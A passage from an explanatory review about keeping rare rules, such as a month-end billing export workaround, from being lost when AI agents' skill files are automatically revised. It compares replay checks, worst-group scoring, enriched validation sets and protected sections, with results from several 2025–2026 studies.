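The agent completed 95.3 percent of household chores in ALFWorld with about 200 skills. A competing system that stored 5,000 skills completed 97.5 percent. Without the replay check, the agent completed 75.0 percent, and the system accepted 46 revisions instead of ten. Nine of the 46 made at least one measure worse. The replay check may not account for the whole 20-point difference, since Ma and colleagues were also training the agent's weights. When they froze the trained weights and changed only the library, the agent completed 78.6 percent of chores with no skills, 89.0 percent with the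 initial library and 95.3 percent with the final one. The 6.3-point gain between the initial and final libraries is a safer estimate of the combined effect of all the library changes.

Ma and colleagues' system rejects any revision that it cannot check against at least one relevant run. A month-end skill with no stored runs would therefore stay unchanged. This is safer for rare content than accepting an edit because no test failed, but riskier if the skill is wrong. The system can narrow the use of a bad skill but cannot delete it, and the check may be unreliable if the environment has changed since the runs were stored.

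### Scoring groups separately

A gate that misses rare losses because it averages over all tasks can instead score each kind of task separately. Hamm and Zhang's category checks prevented large losses this way in math prompts, but somewhat reduced the average gain. A stricter version judges a prompt only by its score on its worst group. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) examined how reliable that score is, using prompts for detecting toxic comments and contradictions between sentences.

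Worst-group accuracy was much noisier than average accuracy. On one set of comments, the best of 36 prompts raised worst-group accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, but chance alone would produce a gain of 2.7 points for the best of 36. On the contradiction task, 17 of 22 optimized prompts were significantly better than the original over the whole test. When Marchenko and Somov split the same answers at random into ten groups and scored the worst one, no significant gains remained. Splitting a test into k equal groups increases the uncertainty in each group's score by a factor of roughly √k, so measuring each of ten groups as precisely as the whole takes ten times as many tasks. Their groups were equal in size, but a month-end group in an ordinary sample would be far smaller than the rest, so its score would be even noisier.

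The worst group can also change. One prompt raised accuracy on comments in Amharic, originally the worst language, by 6.1 points, but the worst-group score rose only 2.4 points because German had become the lowest. For preserving old abilities, it matters more that the score can miss a loss. If success on month-end exports falls from 90 to 60 percent while another category is at 55 percent, the worst-group score does not change. Comparing each category with its own earlier level would detect the fall.

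Other methods choose between prompts by their worst-case performance. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) protects the weakest groups while preserving average quality, but it selects from an existing pool, so it can't restore a rule that every prompt in the pool has lost. *DRO-InstructZero* (2025) scores each prompt on the least favorable mix of tasks within a set distance of the usual one. If that range includes a mix in which 6 percent of tasks are month-end exports, losing the workaround could lower the score by 3 points instead of half a point. Neither method has to preserve a rule through repeated rewriting, which is what a relevant trial would test.

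### Giving rare cases more weight

An evaluator can also raise the share of rare cases in the validation set. If month-end exports make up 10 percent of the set instead of 1 percent, losing the workaround lowers the score by 5 points. Detecting that drop takes about 1,100 tasks per version, compared with 100,000 for an ordinary sample.

However, the score then misrepresents ordinary work. A revision that adds 10 points to success on month-end exports but subtracts 1 point on everything else would raise the enriched score by 0.1 points and lower real performance by almost 0.9. Weighting the results back to their true frequencies removes this bias, but it also makes the workaround's effect tiny again. The extra month-end tasks are better used to enforce a separate minimum score for that category.

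No published trial seems to have tested this on rare rules in an instruction file, though some related methods choose their examples deliberately. *Model Performance-Guided Evaluation Data Selection for Effective Prompt Optimization* (2025) adds pairs of examples that are as far apart in meaning as possible, because random samples are often unrepresentative. This could bring in a month-end export, but it could miss a rare task that resembles common ones. *P^2O* (2026) develops prompts on problems a model still fails, then trains the model's weights on the results. Focusing on failures helps an agent learn a missing rule, but as with APEX, from Wang and colleagues, a task may drop out of the set once its rule works.

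### Text that ordinary edits cannot change

*BONSAI* (2026) argues that once a skill document is narrowly tuned to its tests, fixing one more failure tends to break something it already handled. Protected sections address this by restricting which parts of the document an edit can change.

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) combines a section that ordinary edits cannot overwrite with a limit of about four edits per step and a gate that rejects ties. At the end of each pass through the training tasks, the optimizer compares the previous and current skill on 20 sampled tasks, then writes longer-term guidance into the protected section. It also keeps private notes on which edits have worked. The table shows test accuracy with parts of the design removed.

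| Part removed | SearchQA | SpreadsheetBench | LiveMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.1% | 77.5% | 61.3% |
| Limit on edits | 84.6% | 75.7% | 57.3% |
| Optimizer's notes | 85.1% | 75.7% | 58.1% |
| Notes and protected section | 86.3% | 55.0% | 59.7% |

The protected section made a large difference on spreadsheets and little on the other two benchmarks. But removing it also removed the guidance inside it, so the drop could mean that the guidance was useful, not that it needed protection. The trial did not test the same guidance in a section that any edit could change. The finished skills had also gone through only one to four accepted edits, so they had few chances to lose anything. A sample of 20 tasks would usually contain no month-end export, so the optimizer would have no reason to write the workaround into the section.

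*SkillForge* (2026), which covers skills for cloud technical support, relies on instructions instead. Its optimizer must make minimal changes and never delete working content. It adds frequently needed knowledge to the main text and puts rare items without official documentation in a list of frequently asked questions. This suits the workaround well if the model follows the instructions and the agent later looks in the right place. *GraphSkillAA* (2026) divides skills into fields so a system can test and reverse a change to one field without undoing the others.

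Locking the workaround's text would almost certainly prevent its loss, but the rule could still stop having an effect, as Han and Kim's JSON requirement did.

### What the protection costs

Rerunning every test after every revision becomes slow as a library grows. When Yi and colleagues increased theirs from 10 to 400 skills, the added running time rose from 13 to 28 percent if the system refreshed every skill's tests, but only to 16 percent if it refreshed tests just for skills whose stored runs had changed. Testing only the rules that an edit touches would save more time, but it would miss problems in how rules work together. In a trial where five connected skills changed at once, extra joint tests caught only 52 percent of the failures that the separate tests had missed.

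Whether slower learning is worthwhile depends on how much it protects. The workaround adds half a point to overall success, so giving up 1.5 points on new tasks to keep only the workaround would not be worthwhile unless a wrong invoice is unusually expensive. Giving up those points would be worthwhile if the tests prevent an 11-point loss across the old tasks.

Protection can also preserve mistakes. Yi and colleagues recorded wrong outputs as correct in the histories of 60 skills and then proposed the right fixes. The resulting tests blocked 31 percent of those fixes. Retiring any test that contradicted a known correct answer reduced this to 8 percent, but in everyday work the correct answer is often not known.

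How a test is written affects whether the agent can remove an obsolete rule from the file. Suppose the billing company fixes its export code so that the time zone no longer matters. A test that requires the agent to set UTC would keep that workaround in place indefinitely. If the test requires a successful export with unchanged dates, the agent can delete the workaround and still pass.
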